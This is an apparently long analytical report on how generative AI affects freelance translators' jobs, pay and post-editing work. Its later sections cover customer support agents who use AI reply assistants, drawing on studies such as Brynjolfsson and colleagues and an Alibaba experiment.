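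The median translator earns more than the median worker, although translators earn less on average. Translators' average pay was $66,360, about 5% below the average for the whole economy, which was $69,770 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). A few very high salaries pull up the economy-wide average.

Translators' pay has fallen both relative to the median worker's and in purchasing power. In 2016, Slator reports, the median translator earned 25% more than the median worker. By 2025 the difference had narrowed to 18%. Between 2019 and 2025 translators' median pay rose by 16% while consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so its purchasing power fell by roughly 7%. Low-paid workers in other occupations got unusually large raises after the pandemic, which explains some of the narrowing but not the loss of purchasing power.

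Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that a technology can lower wages in an occupation by letting more people do work that used to require an expert. The official wage data also cover only employees, so they leave out freelancers whose agencies have moved from translation to cheaper post-editing (correcting machine output).

### Freelance translators lost work and web developers didn't

According to the Financial Times, the number of new translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. That fall includes the effects of anything else that changed freelancing in those years. Qiao, Rui and Xiong tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023). They collected the job histories of freelancers on one international platform from May 2022 to October 2023, leaving out the two months around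 the release. They then paired translators with freelancers who design buildings, a field where ChatGPT was of little use, matching them by experience, prices, ratings and number of earlier jobs. They did the same for web developers.

Compared with the building designers, translators took on 9% fewer translation jobs a month and earned about 30% less from them. Web developers got 6% more jobs and earned 66% more. The drop in translators' jobs grew from about 7% in January 2023 to 12% that October, presumably because clients needed time to find out what the model could do.

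These percentages have the same weakness as those in the Upwork study of writers, because most freelancers have no job in most months. The researchers presumably added one to the number of jobs before taking logarithms, so going from one job to none counts as a fall of 0.69. The estimated average fall of 0.094 then suggests about 0.14 fewer jobs per month. The average translator in the data took on only 0.43 jobs per month, so the loss would be closer to 30% than to 9%.

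The estimated loss of earnings depends heavily on the method. It was 15% instead of 30% when Qiao and colleagues built the comparison group another way. As with the writers, a good record apparently did not protect translators. Those with an above-median number of past jobs lost about 14% of their jobs on the published scale, against 4% for the others.

The web developers' gains are harder to believe. Qiao and colleagues also compared eleven other kinds of work with building design, and nearly all of them did better. Photographers' earnings supposedly rose by 177%, which ChatGPT can't have caused. More likely, the building designers had a bad year, perhaps because higher interest rates slowed construction, and everyone else looked successful by comparison. That would also explain why developers appeared to gain in the same months that Demirci and colleagues found fewer postings for software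 work. If so, Qiao and colleagues' study understates translators' losses, and it shows only that developers did much better than translators, not that ChatGPT brought developers more work.

Interpreters seem to have done slightly better than translators. In a category that combines interpreting with language tutoring, jobs per freelancer fell by 7%, and the fall in earnings was within the margin of error.

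### Why the same model hurt translators first

Qiao and colleagues explain the difference with a small model of a market. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in a job, and a freelancer's cost per job falls from c to (1 − a)c. But some clients now do the job without a freelancer, so the highest price that anyone would pay, S(a), falls as well. If n freelancers compete and b measures how quickly the price drops when they offer more, each of them does

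q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / ((n + 1)b)

jobs. Everything depends on the gap between what clients would pay and what the job costs the freelancer. As long as an improvement in AI lowers the cost by more than it lowers S, freelancers do more jobs and earn more profit. After that point, which the paper calls the inflection point, each further improvement hurts them.

If S = 100 − 60a² and c = 40 (invented numbers), the turning point comes when AI can do a third of the tasks.

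| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest price a client would pay | Freelancer's cost | Jobs per freelancer (100 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| One third | 93 | 27 | 111 |
| Two thirds | 73 | 13 | 100 |
| All | 40 | 0 | 67 |

In late 2022 ChatGPT could do most of an ordinary translation job, because the client already had the complete source text and only needed to paste it in. Building an online shop still required somebody to decide what the shop should do, connect the payment system and find out why it didn't work on an old phone. ChatGPT mostly helped the developer write and check pieces of code. According to the Financial Times, AI took over the laborious part of programming but the creative part of translation, working out how to say something in another language, and left translators with the more routine part.

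The turning point follows from the model's assumption that clients leave freelancers faster and faster as AI improves, so it isn't a discovery. Qiao and colleagues test the idea using the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. As the model predicts, no market that had lost from the first version of ChatGPT gained from GPT-4. But only three markets had lost from the first version, and GPT-4 came so soon afterwards that its estimated effect may include delayed reactions to the earlier version.

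Later events fit the model better. Web development's share of Upwork postings fell more than any other category's between early 2025 and early 2026, by which time AI models could build a simple website from a description. Developers may have had the same problem as translators, a few years later.

### Does cheaper translation create more work?

Translators might still gain from lower prices. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, a technology that makes output cheaper can raise employment if customers respond by buying much more. Companies leave most of their text in one language because translating it costs too much, so demand for translation has a lot of room to grow.

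But if translation became, say, 40% cheaper, clients would have to order 67% more just to keep total spending constant. Translators would still lose income if machines did a growing share of the work without human correction. If clients used to have 100 pages translated, 50 of them by people, and now have 200 translated, 40 of them by people, translators have lost a fifth of their work even though the total volume has doubled. The Financial Times has heard that more companies are beginning to skip the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's output.

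Revenue figures don't settle the question either. Frey writes that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a 10% increase, while consumer prices rose by about 18%. If the figures aren't adjusted for inflation, the industry shrank slightly in real terms. The figures may also cover other countries, since $37 billion would be nearly half a million dollars for every translator and interpreter in the US. In any case, an agency's revenue can grow while it pays translators less.

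Some translators in Indonesia have more work but earn less. For *Navigating Disruption*, Sunardi (2025) surveyed ten translation agencies and freelancers in February 2025. None agreed that AI had increased their revenue, and seven disagreed. One said they had more projects, but that most were now post-editing at lower rates. If prices fall by 40% and orders rise by 30%, for example, revenue falls by 22%. Sunardi concludes that the industry is changing rather than facing displacement. Because the sample was small and chosen for convenience, it can't show what is typical in Indonesia, but the answers are consistent with demand growing too little to make up for lower prices.

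### Vacancies and official projections

The OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracks online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019 and examines where machine translation might complement them as well as replace them. The data cover more countries than most research on the subject, but they end three years before ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether vacancies have fallen since 2022. The vacancies are also for salaried jobs, while the clearest recent losses are among freelancers.

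Official US job projections used to be very optimistic. *Optimistic outlook for ASL interpreter job growth*, a blog post by the William Woods ASL interpreting programme, quotes the 2012 projection, and Slator quotes the 2016 one.

| Starting year | Jobs at the start | Projection | Later official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 63,600 | About 93,000 by 2022 | 78,300 in 2023 |
| 2016 | 68,200 | 80,300 by 2026 | 73,900 in 2025 |
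| 2025 | 73,900 | 75,400 by 2035 | |

The occupation gained only half the jobs that the bureau had projected for 2012 to 2022, even with an extra year. Machine translation may explain the shortfall, but the forecast could have been wrong for other reasons.

The bureau's newest projection is 2% employment growth in ten years, compared with 3% for all occupations. Many of its reasons for expecting growth concern interpreters, such as the increasing use of video calls with a sign language interpreter. It says computers can't yet match human work in most cases of written translation, which is a risky assumption for a forecast that runs to 2035. It also expects about 6,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or move to another occupation.

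## Translators who correct machine output

Much of the paid translation work that remains is post-editing, the correction of machine output. Lesznyák (2026), in *The status of post-editing in the language industry*, compares successive editions of the European Language Industry Survey, which show that machine translation was used in just over 30% of professional translation in 2023, 40% in 2024 and more than half in 2025. Freelancers get a large share of this work. In GTS Translation's *The State of Machine Translation Post-Editing (MTPE) in 2025*, 49% of 212 freelancers said they post-edit frequently, 39% occasionally and 12% never. The company had contacted 3,300 people, so those with strong feelings about the subject may be overrepresented.

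### From last year's manual to this year's

Suppose a manufacturer of heat pumps needs its new 10,000-word manual in Polish. It sends the file to a translation agency, whose software splits the text into segments, mostly single sentences, and looks up each one in a translation memory, a database of sentences the agency has translated before. If the new manual repeats "Tighten the four screws" from last year's, the software inserts the existing Polish translation. If the new manual has six screws, the software offers the old translation as a near match and a person changes the number. Let's say this covers 4,500 words.

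A machine translates the other 5,500, and it may also make the first round of corrections. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) describes a system at the agency Welocalize in which a language model retrieves the style guide for the relevant language and then revises the machine translation. Nunziatini and Speroni evaluated the system on 71,262 segments from real jobs and had 60 professional translators assess 6,618 of them. *DATAmundi Reports Leading Translation Benchmark Results* (Stasimioti, 2026) describes a system from a Welocalize competitor that translates a file, corrects and evaluates its own translation, and sends back the finished file.

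Other software then estimates which sentences are likely to contain errors. One method uses a model trained on mistakes that people have marked in earlier translations. Another measures the translation model's uncertainty by running it ten times with random parts of the network switched off and flagging the words whose probability changes a lot between runs. An agency can use these estimates to send only the doubtful sentences to a translator. The *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026) also contain a method for deciding whether a text needs a person at all. Several language models assess whether the translation is fit to publish, and a statistical formula combines the results.

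The translator then corrects some or all of the Polish text, and someone at the manufacturer's Polish branch reviews it. The approved sentences go into the translation memory, so next year's manual will contain less new text.

### Light and full post-editing

Clients can order light or full post-editing. In light post-editing, the translator makes the text accurate and understandable but leaves clumsy wording alone. In full post-editing, the result should be as good as a careful human translation. For example, a machine might translate a warning in a manual as "Before cleaning, you should disconnect the appliance from the mains, since otherwise there is a danger of electric shock." A light post-editor leaves this unchanged because it is correct. A full post-editor shortens it to "Disconnect the unit from the mains before cleaning" and puts the danger on a separate line. "Unit" replaces "appliance"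 to match the company's other manuals.

Light post-editing made more sense when machine translation was full of bad grammar and a client could save money by tolerating some of it. Current models produce much less clumsy wording. The remaining job is to find places where the translation means something different from the original, and a translator has to compare the two texts to do that in both light and full post-editing.

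### How fast a translator has to work

Agencies usually pay less per word for post-editing than for translation because they expect it to go faster. For example, a translator who charges $0.12 a word and translates 400 words an hour earns $48 an hour. If an agency offers $0.06 a word for post-editing, the translator would have to correct 800 words an hour to earn the same. At 600 words an hour, 50% faster than before, they would earn $36 an hour.

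*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland. Belgian agencies paid a mean of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, before discounts for reused text. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts told the Financial Times that agencies had cut rates by about half. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that a large agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing.

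| Case | Rate for translation | Rate for post-editing | Speed needed for the same hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $0.12 a word | $0.06 a word | 2.0 times as fast |
| Belgian agencies, mean | €0.10 a word | €0.06 a word | 1.7 times as fast |
| Belgian agencies, median | €0.09 a word | €0.05 a word | 1.8 times as fast |
| Čermoch's subtitles | $5 a minute | $1.50 a minute | 3.3 times as fast |

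ChatGPT saved 40% of the time in Noy and Zhang's experiment. If post-editing saved as much, the mean Belgian rates would be fair, at least by the hour, but translators would need more orders to fill the same working week.

It is harder to say whether translators reach these speeds. The best recent measurements come from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which logged every keystroke of 24 professional post-editors. The fastest of those working into Dutch post-edited more than 300 characters a minute. At six characters per word, including the space, that is about 3,000 words an hour, or 1.2 seconds per word. At $0.06 a word, they would earn $180 an hour.

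Few translators could earn at that rate for a whole week. These were the fastest people in the experiment, and at top speed the main task of about 6,800 words took little more than two hours. The researchers also removed any pause of more than five minutes, and their editing program had no glossary or translation memory to consult.

Rates from the Belgian survey suggest a much lower speed. Freelancers whom agencies paid by the hour for post-editing got a mean of €33, the same as they would earn for 550 words at €0.06 a word. If agencies set the two rates to be roughly equivalent, they expect about 550 words an hour. However, only seven people reported an hourly rate.

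Checking facts as well as language takes longer still. The Open Knowledge Association pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Its founder, who writes as 7804j, reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* that 119 articles took 1,068 hours in late 2025, or about nine hours each, and says that human verification is the slowest step.

### Reading that nobody pays for

The figure of $48 an hour also holds only if the agency pays for every word the translator has to read. Tadhg Mac Eoghain (Timothy McKeon in English) translates EU documents into Irish for agencies. In *The Art of Translation reduced to Data* he writes that a new assignment often arrives with 45% of the text already filled in from the translation memory. The agency pays only for the rest, but expects him to check the whole document for accuracy and consistency. It also expects him to add new terms to the glossary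 without pay.

The translator of the heat pump manual would earn $330 for post-editing 5,500 words at $0.06 each, which takes just under seven hours at 800 words an hour. If reading through the 4,500 reused words takes another three hours, the hourly income is $33, even though the translator has doubled their speed. Discounts for reused words are normal in Belgium, where Girletti and Lefer found that agencies paying by the word applied them in 72% of cases for translation and 81% for post-editing.

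Most freelancers in both countries would rather charge for post-editing by the hour, because they can't know in advance how bad the machine translation is. Belgian agencies mostly pay by the word anyway. The agency Translated tries to combine the two. According to its *Fair rate policy*, it measures how many seconds per word its translators need to check and correct a text and bases the word rate on this. At 4.5 seconds a word, a translator gets through 800 words an hour and earns $48 at a rate of $0.06 a word. At six seconds, the rate would have to be $0.08 to give the same hourly pay. This protects translators from bad machine output better than a fixed discount does. But slower-than-average translators still earn less, and if everyone speeds up to earn more, the measured time falls and so may the rate.

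### Why fluent errors are easy to miss

Someone who translates from scratch reads a sentence, decides what it means and writes it in the other language. A post-editor has to understand both the original and the machine's version, and work out whether their meanings differ. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough checking means looking at both texts at once and questioning each of them, which he finds two or three times harder than translating. Another translator described the strain of rushing to maintain an hourly income while not letting any errors through.

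Errors in machine translations used to be easier to find because many came with bad grammar, which prompted the editor to slow down and check the original. When a sentence is fluent but has the wrong number in it, nothing in the wording prompts the editor to check.

Sarti and colleagues tested how often professionals catch errors of this kind. They machine-translated 51 short English documents, both medical abstracts and social media posts, into Italian and Dutch. They planted 13 critical errors, for example by swapping numbers, garbling acronyms or deleting a "no". Twelve translators per language corrected the texts. A quarter of the translators saw plain text, and the rest saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights came from one of three sources: other translators' edits, a model trained on marked errors, or the translation model's own uncertainty.

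Translators who saw plain text corrected 44% of the planted errors, while those who saw highlights corrected 60% to 63%. Each condition had only six people, so the benefit of the highlights is uncertain, but every group missed many errors. In one medical abstract, "no significant differences were found" had become "significant differences were found", and 14 of the 24 translators left it that way. Only one of the six without highlights noticed that two numbers had been swapped.

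Even when an error was highlighted, translators didn't always fix it. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages, but the translators who saw them corrected only 60% of those errors. A likely reason is that the software raised too many false alarms. It highlighted 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch text, and translators changed only a quarter of the highlighted text in Italian and a fifth in Dutch. One participant called the highlights an eye distraction. Another stopped paying attention to them after noticing that some errors weren't highlighted.

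Highlights also did not make people consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators worked more slowly on medical abstracts with highlights than they did without them, in some cases taking twice as long, and the same proportion worked faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators stop to look up highlighted medical terms but can fix an awkward phrase in a post in seconds.

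The study used Meta's NLLB, a translation model much weaker than today's best. That matters less for the result on critical errors, because the researchers made up those errors themselves. Nobody in the study translated the documents from scratch, so it can't show whether doing so would have produced fewer serious errors. I would be surprised if many translators dropped the "no" from a sentence they were writing themselves, but they make other mistakes.

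Post-editing is worth less to clients when the machine makes fewer errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10,000-word machine translation contains ten serious errors and a post-editor catches 44% of them. At $0.06 a word, the client pays $600 to remove 4.4 errors, or $136 for each. If a newer model makes only two serious errors and the editor, who now rarely finds any, catches 30% of them, the client pays $1,000 for each error removed. Clients who would lose less than that from an error will stop paying for post-editing, as some companies already have.

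### Translators who refuse, and those who gain

One of Mac Eoghain's agencies emailed him to say that all German-to-Irish jobs for an important client would now be post-editing, which halved his pay. He says that machine translation between these two languages is poor and that correcting it is often more work than translating from scratch. He told the agency that he doesn't do post-editing, and the next day he saw several online advertisements for German-to-Irish translators. When he wrote his essay, he didn't know whether the agency had found anyone.

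He could refuse because few people translate into Irish. Irish became a full official language of the EU in 2022, which created a backlog of documents in addition to the daily workload. He estimates that the EU institutions employ close to 200 Irish translators and still need freelancers. When agencies ask him to lower his rates, he says no and generally gets the job anyway. He points out that someone who translates between English and French can't bargain like this.

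Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they also refuse post-editing, and that less skilled people are taking their place. Post-editing may give these newcomers a way into the profession, though at rates that drove others out.

Some translators earn good money from post-editing. At $0.06 a word, a translator who can correct 1,000 words an hour without lowering quality makes $60, more than the $48 in the illustration. Swiss freelancers who post-edit for direct clients, without an agency, charge a mean of CHF 94 an hour, according to Girletti and Lefer, slightly more than the CHF 90 they charge for revising human translations. Swiss agencies pay about CHF 50 an hour for post-editing, though only six people reported that rate. CIOL's *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026) lists finding direct clients as one strategy for freelancers, along with learning to use AI and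 specialising in more valuable kinds of text.

Translators who post-edit a lot tend to think better of machine translation. *Psychological consequences of the digital transformation of the translation industry* (Christensen, Bundgaard and Flanagan, 2024) cites a study by Sakamoto and colleagues that found this correlation and also found that more experienced translators liked the technology less. Practice may make post-editing more pleasant, but the correlation could also arise because translators who hate it, like Mac Eoghain, avoid it. A positive view of machine translation had very little to do with translators' job satisfaction.

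Hourly pay removes the pressure to rush, but it can be very low. A job advertisement from the Open Knowledge Association offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, according to 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*. That is about $2.30 an hour for someone who works the full 40 hours. The association sets no quotas, yet Wikipedia's editors still found invented citations in some articles and signs that translators hadn't read their own output. The editors decided to block any translator who gets four warnings within six months for text that fails verification and then offends again. 7804j says that well under 1% of the 10,000 published articles drew complaints of this kind. The true error rate may be higher, since nobody has checked all of them.

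### Where people still translate from scratch

Machine translation is less common at the expensive end of the market. Lesznyák cites interviews in which translation experts in this sector reported using far less of it than the researchers had expected. The reasons vary with the kind of text, as does how well they protect translators from machine translation.

**Certified legal documents** still need a human translator mostly because of liability. An immigration office that needs a foreign birth certificate usually wants a translation with a signed statement that it is complete and accurate. In some countries, only a court-authorised translator may sign. A model can easily translate the names, dates and standard phrases in a birth certificate, so the applicant is paying the translator mainly for the signature.

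A translator who signs a certified translation can still start from a machine draft, and translators have less protection when a legal text needs no certificate. The European Commission attaches a notice to its machine translations saying that it "accepts no liability for possible errors". A Spanish translator told Mac Eoghain that the Commission had dropped many freelancers in favour of this system. When readers only need a rough idea of what a document says, the Commission apparently doesn't need anyone to take responsibility for the wording.

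**Medical texts** need people for both quality and liability. The deleted "no" in the experiment by Sarti and colleagues reversed a study's finding. Another planted error changed the enzyme name "alkaline phosphatase" to "protein kinase", and seven of the 24 translators didn't correct it. In a patient's records, mistakes like these could affect treatment, and the hospital would be responsible for them. But the experiment also shows that having one person correct a machine translation isn't enough to make it safe. If the text matters enough, a second person should compare it with the original, which uses up part of the saving.

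In literary translation, the quality of the machine's prose and the reader's preference both matter. In a study published in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference*, four language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, translated news, literature and poetry between English and Dutch. The literary translations had a rich vocabulary and varied grammar, but the news and poetry translations did not. The researchers could clearly distinguish the machine translations from human ones, and the machine translations were more alike than human translations are.

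So a limited vocabulary is no longer a good argument against machine translation of novels, though it may still be one for poems. A better argument is that machine translations tend to sound alike, while a publisher of a foreign novel wants it to sound like its author. But measures of vocabulary and grammar can't show whether readers enjoy a translation, and some readers may not care who or what produced it. Newer models may also write with more variety than the ones in this test.

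Some clients prefer human work outside literature too. Mac Eoghain belongs to Guerrilla Media Collective, a cooperative that refuses to use translation software and assigns a translator and an editor to every text. He says its clients, including foundations and universities, willingly pay more, partly for the quality and partly out of solidarity. But the cooperative still feels the competition from cheaper agencies, and he can't live on this work alone.

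For less-resourced languages, which have little text for models to learn from, the main reason is quality. But the number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a machine translates a language. Irish has few speakers, yet Mac Eoghain calls machine translation between Irish and English "alarmingly accurate", because Irish and EU law have produced a large collection of texts in both languages. Far fewer texts exist in both German and Irish, and he finds the results poor. The agency switched his German-to-Irish jobs to post-editing anyway, so bad machine output didn't protect his rate. He had some bargaining power because few other people could do the work.

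## Support agents who receive suggestions from an AI assistant

Unlike translation post-editors, who correct what a machine has already written, agents in some customer support departments talk to the customer themselves while a model suggests what to say. The best-known study of such an assistant is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. It followed 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software to small American firms.

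The agents, most of whom work in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat takes about 40 minutes, and the agent spends much of that time finding out what is wrong. A customer who can't log in may have left caps lock on, forgotten the password or lost access to the account.

### What the assistant learned from

The assistant's developer started with one of OpenAI's GPT models and trained it further on the company's past chats, labeled by whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the company considered that agent a top performer. The model could learn from these which replies tended to lead to a quick solution, without anyone writing down rules. The best agents, for example, often ask more questions before they decide what the problem is, which takes longer at first but wastes less time on the wrong problem. The developer also trained the model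 to prefer sympathetic replies.

During a chat, the assistant shows the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's technical documentation. The agent can send a suggestion, change it or ignore it. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions. When the assistant has too little training data for a situation, it suggests nothing.

### 15% more problems solved per hour

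The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Agents first had to take a three-hour course taught by only two people, and the budget limited the number of licences, so colleagues on the same team got access in different months. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to use difference-in-differences, comparing agents who had just received the assistant with agents who didn't have it.

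With the assistant, agents solved 0.30 more problems an hour, up 15% from an average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes, or 8.5%, shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Managers decided which agents got the assistant first, and they tended to choose those who were already more productive. Their choices would overstate the benefit only if they had also picked agents who were about to improve anyway. A small pilot in August 2020 makes this less likely, because the 22 agents the company chose at random gained about as much as those in the main rollout. But the researchers couldn't identify the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the 22 with all their colleagues.

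The gains went mostly to weaker and newer agents, who solved about 30% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth of agents improved the most, by 36%. (The 2023 version of the paper reported gains of 14% for all agents and 34% for novices.) New agents with the assistant took two months to reach 2.5 solved problems an hour, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

The most skilled fifth of agents didn't solve more problems per hour with the assistant. They handled slightly more chats but solved a slightly smaller share of them, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Perhaps the suggestions distracted them, or they sent an adequate suggestion when they would otherwise have written something better.

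### Learning or copying?

The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the largest of these outages to see what agents could do without it. If agents only copied the suggestions, they should return to their old speed during an outage.

Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster during its outages than before they got it. After three months, they were faster even without suggestions, so they had apparently learned something. Ordinary practice could also have made them faster, but agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions in their first month showed no improvement during outages, while those who had followed them closely improved quickly. An agent who tries a suggestion can see how the customer reacts and use the same approach again.

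The test isn't perfect, because agents who follow suggestions may also be keener to learn in general. The estimates are also imprecise, and the estimated time saving is larger during outages (15–25%) than when the assistant was working (10–15%). Agents are unlikely to work faster without the assistant, so the outages may have happened to affect easier chats.

### Spreading the best agents' methods

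The researchers think the gains are uneven because the assistant passes on what the best agents do. Its suggestions give weak agents new ideas but mostly repeat what top agents already do.

The text of the chats supports this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar the messages of strong and weak agents were, on a scale where 1 means the same content. The similarity was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it, and the weaker agents changed their writing more. The same agent's chats in different months had a similarity of 0.67, so the assistant closed about half of the gap between 0.55 and that level. Some of the increase could reflect changes in what customers asked about.

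The assistant also saved the most time on moderately rare problems. Chats about payroll and account access, which make up half of the total, became about 10% shorter. Chats about moderately rare topics became 14% shorter, and those about the rarest topics 11%. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, and the model had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. Moderately rare problems are ones that many colleagues have solved but a particular agent has never seen.

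However, training on the top agents' chats may not explain all of the assistant's benefit. GPT could already write polite, fluent English, and the links lead to documentation that the company already had. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT helped weak writers most, even though it had no special training on strong writers' work. Nobody tested the support assistant without the top agents' chats, so it's unclear how much they added.

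### Politer customers and fewer people leaving

Agents' English improved, according to a language model that rated how easy their messages were to understand and how much they sounded like a native speaker's. Agents in the Philippines already wrote good English, but they improved more than agents in the United States.

Customers' messages became friendlier, with their average tone rising by 0.18 from 0.14 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Requests to speak to a manager, which had occurred in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Agents with less than six months of experience left at a rate about 10 percentage points below the usual 25%. This last result is the weakest, because the company may have given its limited licences to people it expected to stay.

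None of this directly measures how the agents felt. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas asked agents at a meal delivery company about their feelings. The assistant improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat, especially newer and weaker ones. It worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels, apparently because work without the assistant seemed harder by comparison. In a telemarketing experiment that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, AI support left the less skilled sales agents stressed and made the more skilled ones more motivated.

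Some agents also have to convince customers that they are human. The American union CWA says rigid scripts and AI tools lead callers to mistake workers for machines. Fast replies may be one reason. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas found that customers who had just dealt with an unsuccessful chatbot suspected they were still talking to it if the human agent replied too quickly. Slower replies improved their mood.

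### Should the best agents be paid for their chats?

The best agents supplied many of the examples that the assistant learned from, but they gained least from it and could even lose money. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses, usually for speed and solved problems, make up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. The managers believed that the assistant had probably raised bonuses, but said that companies often make targets harder when too many agents reach them. For example, if a company raises the target for a bonus by 15%, from 2.5 solved problems an hour to about 2.9, an agent who solves 2.7 with or without the assistant loses the bonus because colleagues have improved.

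The 2024 working paper includes the question of "whether and how workers should be compensated" for the training data they provide. In the published version, the same passage, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, includes only the question of how these dynamics will play out over the long run.

A company could reply that it has already paid for the chats through wages. Agents have little bargaining power over old chats because the company has the recordings, but it still needs good answers to new problems. The top agents in the study increasingly followed the suggestions, even though this slightly reduced the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own answers, there will be less to train later versions of the assistant on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this yet, since agents who started with a later version gained as much in their first month as those who had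 started earlier.

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) warns that workers may withhold knowledge if they expect an employer to use it against them. Withholding knowledge is difficult in a chat that the company records, but an agent can easily decide not to look for a better solution. Paying people specifically to improve the assistant would avoid having to value each old chat. One manager said some contact centres already have skilled agents review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones.

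### The work of 100 agents for 87

If each agent solves 15% more problems and customers have no more problems than before, about 87 agents can do the work of 100 (100 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 87), which saves 13% of working hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the saving at 12%, probably because they calculated it from the earlier 14% estimate (100 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 88).

A company could get from 100 agents to 87 within three months without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. By industry estimates, about 60% of contact centre agents leave each year, which is five a month in a team of 100. The possible reduction depends on how experienced the agents are. If all 100 are new and become 30% more productive, 77 are enough, but a team of veterans who gain nothing would still need all 100.

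Better service may also lead customers to ask more questions, since they usually don't pay for each chat but long waits put some of them off. If requests for help rise by 15% as a result, there is work for all 100 agents. CX Network's *Before you cut your contact center workforce for AI agents* reports a Gartner survey in which about 20% of customer service leaders had reduced their number of agents because of AI. Most reported that the number was stable, partly because call volume was still rising.

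The study doesn't show which of these happened at the software company, because it has no data on hiring or total demand for agents. It also has few observations of agents more than five months after they got the assistant. The product and the questions about it were fairly stable, so old chats were a good guide to new ones. The model dated from about two years before ChatGPT.

### What newer assistants change

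The largest newer experiment found a much smaller time saving. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year of experience. In early 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats became only 1.1% shorter. By the same calculation as before, work that took 100 agents would still take 99.

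One reason is that agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The chats were also short, averaging under eight minutes, and finding out what the customer wanted took only 36 seconds of that. Agents who did use the suggestions saved an estimated 4.1% of chat time.

Ratings improved slightly, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges hadn't changed, so the assistant could help an agent explain a decision but not offer a better one. Similarly, Zhang and Narayandas found that the assistant at the company they studied hardly improved the mood of customers with repeat complaints, many of which came from delivery problems that the agent couldn't fix.

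At Alibaba, too, the lowest-rated agents gained the most. Access to the assistant raised ratings for the bottom fifth of agents by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered them for the top fifth by 0.28. Ni and colleagues suggest that the best agents used the assistant to start other chats sooner and then left the first customer waiting.

These two figures may be too large. Among the weakest agents, the ratings of those with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98. That rise is almost exactly the estimated effect, which implies that similar agents without the assistant hardly improved. But some agents are in the bottom fifth only because they had a few unlucky weeks, and their ratings should recover without help. Among the top agents, ratings fell from 4.01 to 3.85, which is less than the estimated loss, even though some decline is likely after an unusually good month. This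 comparison isn't conclusive, because the averages and the estimates may weight agents differently. In the American study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem and found no strong sign of it.

Experienced agents can benefit when their trainers use AI. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied a European financial company where software analysed all of an agent's calls and a trainer used the results in regular one-on-one sessions. The agents never used AI themselves. Trainers had previously listened to three calls per agent. With the new training, newer agents put callers on hold less often to look for answers, and experienced ones learned to use fewer filler words. The software isn't generative. Only two of the five teams got the new training, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

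| Study | Help for agents | Average effect | New or weak agents | Experienced or top agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | 15% more problems solved per hour | About 30% more | No more, slightly lower quality |
| Ni and colleagues | Suggested diagnosis and solution | Chats 1.1% shorter | 5.7% shorter | No significant change, lower ratings |
| Harvard Business School AI Institute, on Zhang and Narayandas | Suggested replies | Replies 22% faster | About 70% faster for a brand-new agent | Smaller gains |
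| Fouarge and colleagues | Feedback through a trainer | Calls about 10% shorter | 17% shorter | 7% shorter |

The newest assistants also carry out some on-screen tasks for the agent. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that advisers for 25 of the cosmetics company's North American brands now close a case in about two and a half minutes instead of seven. Issuing a discount code used to take ten minutes and about 15 screens. Now the adviser types a request, and the code is ready in about a minute. These are company figures without a comparison group. If they are right, much of the saving would come from replacing clumsy software, so agents who already had good software would gain less.

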